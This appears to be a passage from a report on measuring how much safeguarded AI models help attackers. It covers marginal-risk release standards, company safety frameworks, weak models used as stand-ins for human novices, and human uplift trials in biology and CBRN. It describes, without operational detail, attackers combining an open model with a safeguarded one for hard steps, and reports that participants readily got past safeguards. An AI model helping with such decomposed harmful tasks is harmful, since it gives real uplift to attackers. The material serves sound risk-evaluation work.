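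In the reversed case, stricter refusals on the safeguarded model protect less than they used to. If the provider of S blocked the second hard step completely, the attack would still succeed 31 percent of the time. Most attacks on tasks that suit the open model would not involve S, so S's provider would have nothing to detect.

### Marginal risk as a release standard

If a new model adds little to what attackers already have, its developer may conclude that it can safely release the model or relax its safeguards. Defenders of this standard argue that if attackers can download another model that is just as useful to them, withholding the new one protects no one and deprives honest users of it.

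Wallace and colleagues applied this reasoning to gpt-oss. A developer can do little about an open model after publishing it, so they considered what the model would add to existing technology, and gave this more weight than earlier OpenAI releases had. They concluded that gpt-oss posed "a minimal marginal risk" compared with other open models. The comparison probably exaggerated how much gpt-oss added, because they had retrained it but not the other models.

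Critics object that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose a developer may release any model that raises total risk by less than 5 points, and each new model raises it by 4. Ten releases would then raise the total by 40 points, even though each one met the standard. A rule that allowed no increase would prevent this in theory, but a small test may fail to detect even a large increase. A single developer who ignores the rule also raises the baseline for everyone who follows it.

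The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* rejects precedent as a reason to publish a model's weights and argues that developers should first have credible evidence that they can control the risks. Its example is from 2025, when Anthropic kept the weights of Claude Opus 4 private and warned that the model might help people develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An updated version of DeepSeek R1, which anyone could download, scored higher on a general set of benchmarks. The centre acknowledges that those benchmarks do not match Anthropic's risk tests, so R1 was not necessarily as dangerous as Opus 4, but a company could easily have cited its release as a precedent.

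A comparison with the best existing model can also miss complementary strengths. Suppose attackers have one open model that solves 60 percent of harmful tasks, and a developer releases another with the same score. If the models' failures have a correlation of 0.4, an attacker who uses both and can check the results will solve about 74 percent of the tasks, 14 points more than with either model alone. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open models one at a time, which could not reveal this effect.

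Judging each model by its marginal risk can also leave no company responsible for a risk that several create together. If two companies sell safeguarded models with the same capabilities and safeguards, each model adds almost no risk while the other is available. In the original six-step example, each company could truthfully report an uplift near zero, although withdrawing both models would reduce the attack's success rate from 29 to 7 percent. An evaluator can avoid this result by measuring the uplift from all safeguarded models together as well as from each one.

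The defenders are right about the immediate effect of withholding a single model, and the critics are right about what happens when every developer applies the same standard year after year. One compromise would be to measure each release against the models available on a fixed date and limit the total increase since then. The ten releases above would reach a 20-point limit after the fifth, and the developer would then have to show better safeguards or keep the next model private. Somebody would still have to choose the date and the limit, and a developer outside the agreement could exceed the limit.

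### What company frameworks and the EU Code say

OpenAI has a rule for this situation. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2025, has a section headed "Marginal risk". According to the announcement, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company may change its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says that it would first do four things:

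- Confirm rigorously that the risks have changed.
- Acknowledge the change in its requirements publicly.
- Assess that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- Keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause when it appeared. The fourth condition is easy to meet if the rival has published an open model with no working safeguards, since almost any restriction would be more protective than none.

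The third condition matters most for a two-model attacker, and OpenAI would need to test it with both models together. In the six-step example, suppose the provider relaxes its safeguards so that S answers every hard step instead of half of them. Total success rises from 59 to 66 percent if the rival's open model completes hard steps 80 percent of the time, and from 29 to 66 percent if it completes them only 30 percent of the time. A rival's release therefore gives OpenAI little reason to relax its safeguards unless the rival's model is nearly as good as OpenAI's on the hard steps, which a general capability score would not show.

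The clause may soon change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. The company's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how it decides whether a risk is acceptable and defines risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". The policy has allowed for rivals' behaviour for some time. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum, an Anthropic employee says the company had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, argues that it is better to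 be honest about such limits than to keep promises the company would not follow in practice. But it also raises the concern that other companies will use the update as an excuse to weaken their own safety commitments, which is the same objection that critics of marginal risk make about models.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, starts from the capability levels at which a model could pose severe risks without further protection. These levels are a form of absolute standard, because whether a model reaches one does not depend on what rivals have released. Used alone, though, they have a weakness against an attacker who combines two models, because a model just below a level could still supply the one step that an open model lacks.

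Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote the safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The chapter applies only to the few providers whose models the AI Act treats as posing systemic risk, according to the European Commission. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* from artificialintelligenceact.eu mentions one comparison between models. Providers should publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where needed to reduce risk, unless the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer". In that passage, the comparison affects what a provider has to publish, not whether it may release the model.

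Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's governance framework has a heading for attacks that combine models, although a broader heading could cover them. For each dangerous task, a developer could include in its existing risk reports the success rate of the strongest open model that attackers can obtain, the success rate of that model combined with the developer's own, and the test date. When a new open model came out, regulators could see whether the developer's uplift had fallen because its safeguards had improved or because the open-model baseline had risen.

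## Using a weak model as a stand-in for a human attacker

Anyone who can run Qwen2.5-7B (2024) can run a better open model, so no sensible attacker would choose it today. Brown and colleagues argue that tests with such a model are still useful, because a weak model that complies with harmful requests can serve as a cheap but imperfect substitute for a person without expertise. The uplift it gets from a safeguarded model would then be some evidence of how much a person would get.

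In the cyberattack example, the weak model stands in for someone with beginner-to-intermediate programming skill, who works through the stages of the attack and gives the proprietary model any task they cannot do. The uplift formula stays the same, but its terms change meaning. The score W gets alone now estimates what a person achieves without AI, and the score W and S get together estimates what that person achieves with S.

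This reading stays valid as open models improve, because a person's own knowledge does not grow when a company publishes new weights. But it measures how much S adds to web search, not how much S adds to a strong open model. In an invented example, novices complete 10 percent of tasks with web search, 40 percent with a strong open model, and 45 percent with S. A perfect stand-in for those novices would show an uplift of 35 percentage points from S, even though S adds only 5 points to what they could get from the open model. To measure those 5 points, an evaluator has to add a third condition in which the strong open model helps the stand-in.

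In a footnote, Brown and colleagues liken their assumption to those of scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise models more capable than themselves. In both cases, a weaker party wants good work from a stronger one but can't check all of it, so it must ask useful questions and decide which answers to trust. However, if the stand-in spots more mistakes than people would, an oversight test makes supervision look safer than it is, while a misuse test makes the attacker look more capable than they are.

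### What the stand-in has to get right

Matching a person's score is weak evidence that a model resembles that person. Qwen2.5-7B scores at chance on the biology questions, which is also the expected score for a person who guesses. A valid proxy needs roughly the knowledge of the people it represents, and should make similar mistakes, request help about as well, and accept about as many wrong answers.

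Telling a capable model to act like a beginner does not give it a beginner's knowledge. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026) compared models with 2,359 Norwegian primary-school pupils on reading tests. The pupils got 69 percent of the answers right. Six models told to answer as a typical 10- or 11-year-old who might make mistakes scored between 95.6 and 98.5 percent. More capable models generally matched the pupils less closely. Limiting how much of the text a model could carry forward to the questions brought the scores closer to the pupils'.

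The proposal by Brown and colleagues has the advantage that a weak model doesn't have to simulate a lack of ability. But a small language model has some knowledge of almost every subject, whereas a person's knowledge may be deep in one subject and absent in another. In the reading study, the models' scores were also too similar to reflect the wide variation among pupils. Running one model a hundred times is closer to testing one person a hundred times than to testing a hundred people. This lack of variation matters if the danger comes mainly from the most able tenth of novices.

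Simulated people also tend to be easier to help than real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) tested AI agents on customer-service tasks. The agents succeeded 63.6 percent of the time with real customers and more often with most of the simulated ones, up to 77.8 percent, because the simulated customers supplied all the relevant information at the start and stayed patient when the agent made mistakes. For the same reasons, a stand-in for an attacker could get more out of S than a person would.

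A weak model can also understate what a human attacker could do, because real novices learn as they go. *KnowSim* (2026) describes a common design for simulated users in which a profile sets what the user knows at the start and nothing updates it during the conversation. Someone who spends two months on a project will end up asking better questions than a simulated user whose knowledge stays fixed.

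The evidence on noticing wrong answers comes from *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026), which compared real users' replies to a chatbot with replies that models wrote in their place. When the chatbot disagreed with the user and was right, real users pushed back 19 percent of the time and a simulator based on GPT-6 Luna (2026) did so 21 percent of the time. When the chatbot disagreed and was wrong, real users pushed back 24 percent of the time and the simulator 49 percent. The simulator sometimes corrected a claim that the user it was playing had made. The comparison was exploratory, and another model judged which answers were right. It also covers only users who replied, and some who noticed a mistake may have left instead. A much weaker model might miss at least as many errors as people do, but the evaluator would have to test that.

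### Trials with real novices

The most direct check on the argument is a human uplift trial, which gives some people access to AI and others only the usual resources. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with the internet alone or with the internet and AI. Over eight weeks, without protocols or human guidance, the participants attempted five tasks that together model the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The AI group could use leading models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4 (all 2025), with the safety classifiers switched off.

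Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks, which was the trial's main outcome. The difference is not statistically significant, and by a standard method its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −10 to +7 percentage points. This rules out a very large uplift on this outcome but not a doubling of the success rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to succeed. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

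After seeing these results, the researchers pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 percent of novices complete a task unaided, this estimate implies that 28 percent would complete it with AI, with an interval from 15 to 52 percent. The results for partial progress were more consistent. The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 monitored steps and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

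The participants' experience suggests why the models' strong benchmark scores did not carry over to lab work. The models often gave wrong sequences and materials for one of the tasks, so although people with AI placed their first orders sooner, they were no more likely to order the right things. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine.

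Novices gained much more on written and computer-based work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026; not the Zhang who proposed the attacker profiles) tested 57 people on eight sets of biology problems. Access to models from 2025 raised accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The paper describes the novices as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose about 3.5-fold. Only ten people answered the written questions, and some participants had experience in testing or prompting models, so the result may not hold for novices in general.

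The same study gives the closest available measure of how much a model's score can overstate what a person would achieve. On one set of molecular biology questions, novices with AI scored 25 percent, while a model working alone scored 49 percent. On a broader laboratory test, the scores were 42 and 61 percent. The novices had access to strong models but lost much of the benefit by prompting them poorly or rejecting correct answers. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models did better. On one difficult general test, however, novices with AI outscored the best model working alone, 28 percent to 21 percent.

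The two biology studies used models from the same period, but the written study found a large gain and the laboratory study found a small and uncertain one. The obvious explanation is that laboratory work is physical, though the participants, tasks and safeguards also differed. An automated test with a stand-in is far more like the written study, so its results are better evidence about written tasks than about laboratory work.

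Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, extended human testing to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Most of the team worked at Amazon. Their framework sets a maximum level of expertise for participants in every field and a minimum in all but the nuclear one. For chemistry, participants needed at least one college-level course but could not have a degree. The 527 participants planned an attack set out in a scenario but did not carry out any part of it, and 67 experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model.

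One group planned with a pre-release model from the start, another planned without it, and a third planned without it and then revised the plan with its help. Gupta and colleagues counted an uplift as material only if the model improved the same score in both new and revised plans. Each improvement had to be statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests and at least a tenth of the scale. Only the radiological field met these criteria. The developers then added safeguards, and in a repeat test the model no longer exceeded the threshold.

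The requirement to pass both comparisons is useful because the revision test is weak on its own. No group revised its plans without the model, so some of the improvement may have come from a second day of work. The rule is also strict, so failing it does not prove zero uplift.

The experts rated the model's instructions as expert-level in a substantial share of cases in all four fields, from 19 percent in biology to 69 percent in chemistry. An evaluator who had graded only these answers would have expected uplift in every field, but people showed a material gain in only one. A stand-in that follows S's answers more faithfully than people do could hide this gap between answer quality and human uplift.

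### Errors in both directions

None of these three trials was designed to compare novices with a weak model that received the same help. Without that comparison, the proxy's likely errors have to be inferred from separate results.

| Difference from a human novice | Likely effect on the stand-in's success | Likely effect on measured uplift |
|---|---|---|
| It has read widely | Higher, with and without S | Unclear: a higher baseline leaves less room for S |
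| It never tires or gives up | Higher, especially with S | Too high |
| It copies S's answers without slips | Higher with S | Too high |
| It has no hands | None, if the test scores only a written plan | Too high for physical tasks |
| It can't learn by practice or from a demonstration | Lower over a long project | Too low if S is a good teacher |
| It handles long or complicated answers badly | Lower with S | Too low |

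The second and third columns can differ because uplift is the difference between two scores. For the novices who went from about 5 to 17 percent with AI, the uplift was 12 points. A stand-in that scored 25 percent alone and 60 percent with S would overstate that uplift by 23 points. One that scored 50 percent alone and 60 percent with S would come within 2 points of it, even though it scored far above the novices in both conditions.

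A model that matches people's baseline answers can still mispredict how an intervention changes them. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, had three older models simulate 59,508 participants in an experiment on climate attitudes. The models' errors were only 7 percent larger than those of simple statistical methods when predicting individual answers, but about twice as large when predicting how much each intervention changed people's answers. Choosing the prompt that best matched the untreated participants increased the error in the predicted effect in eight of nine cases.

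Access to S is also an intervention, and uplift is its effect. An evaluator who adjusted a weak model until its unaided score matched that of novices could therefore make the uplift estimate worse without noticing. Climate surveys differ greatly from cyberattacks, so the error may not be the same size, but the evaluator still has to check whether the weak model matches novices in how much its score changes with access to S, as well as in its unaided score.

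### Calibrating on a small group of people

A calibration study gives people and the stand-in the same tasks and measures how far their uplifts differ. It need not involve anything harmful if the evaluator can find harmless tasks of similar difficulty, such as repairing an unfamiliar computer system instead of breaking into one. The steps are:

1. Write down the attacker profile and recruit people who fit it, with an upper limit on expertise as well as a lower one.
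2. Choose the tasks before anyone attempts them, and set some aside for a final check.
3. Let each person do some tasks with S and others without, in random order, with the same time and web access. No one should see the same task twice.
4. Run the stand-in on the same tasks under both conditions.
5. On some tasks, replace a correct answer from S with a wrong one, and count how often the people and the stand-in rely on it. Tell the participants about this afterwards.
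6. Compare the baselines, the totals and the uplifts, and look at which tasks each side solved.
7. Settle any correction, then test it on the tasks set aside.

Each person should do several tasks. If everyone did only one, detecting a rise from 5 to 17 percent with 80 percent power would take about 100 people in each condition. Having each person work under both conditions also removes much of the noise from differences in ability. The analysis has to account for which results came from the same person, because ten tasks from each of twenty people are not 200 independent observations.

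The simplest correction adds the gap on the shared tasks to the stand-in's result on a larger set:

corrected uplift = U(new) + [U(people) − U(shared)]

The corrected uplift is U(new) + (U(people) − U(shared)), where U(new) is the stand-in's uplift on new tasks, and U(people) and U(shared) are the people's and the stand-in's uplift on the tasks both did. If the stand-in gains 26 points on 300 new tasks and 28 points on 40 shared ones, and people gain 12 points on the shared tasks, the corrected uplift is 26 + (12 − 28) = 10 points.

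Whether the stand-in is worth using depends on how closely its gains follow people's gains from task to task. Let s be the standard deviation of the stand-in's uplift across tasks, and d the standard deviation of the gap between people and stand-in. The 95 percent margin is roughly:

1.96 × √(s² / 300 + d² / 40)

If s is 50 points, the margin is about 10 points when d is 25 and about 17 points when d is 50. If people's uplift also had a standard deviation of 50, the 40 human results alone would give a margin of about 15 points. A stand-in that tracks people badly therefore makes the estimate less precise than using no stand-in. Including the differences between participants would widen all these margins.

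A correction applies only to the kind of attacker, task and help that the study covered. The radiological result shows how much uplift from the same model can vary between fields, and a correction from written tasks doesn't apply to laboratory work. Each new version of S also needs a new check, because a model that explains itself better may help people more without helping the stand-in any more than before.

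### Conclusions that do not need calibration

Some results hold even if the weak model is a poor stand-in for a human attacker. In the biology benchmark, software that combined Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-5 (2025) answered about half of the questions correctly. A person who could run that software would get the same answers without knowing any biology. The test therefore shows what written answers a novice with the right tool can get, at least to questions with four options, but not whether the novice could build the tool or use the answers.

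An uncalibrated stand-in is also reasonable for comparing defences. If a new filter cuts the success of one fixed attack from 50 to 20 percent, it has probably made S less useful to people as well. The size of the reduction for people is less certain, because a person who is refused may rephrase the request or try another company's model, and an automated attack with a fixed strategy will do neither. In the written biology study, about 90 percent of participants with AI reported no difficulty getting past the safeguards.

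Without calibration, an evaluator can't say what share of novices would succeed, or how many percentage points S adds for them. Calibration on written tasks wouldn't justify claims about physical ones. Zero uplift for the weak model also doesn't show that novices would get none, since people can watch a demonstration, learn from a failed attempt or ask a friend.

The cheapest good use of the stand-in is to decide which fields to test in human trials. Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people to obtain 527 usable participants, and at that rate few organisations could test every field each time a model changes. Gupta and colleagues also distinguish preliminary screening signals from confirmed findings of risk, and a stand-in's result is a screening signal. The evaluator should still run human trials in a few randomly chosen low-scoring fields to find out what the stand-in misses.
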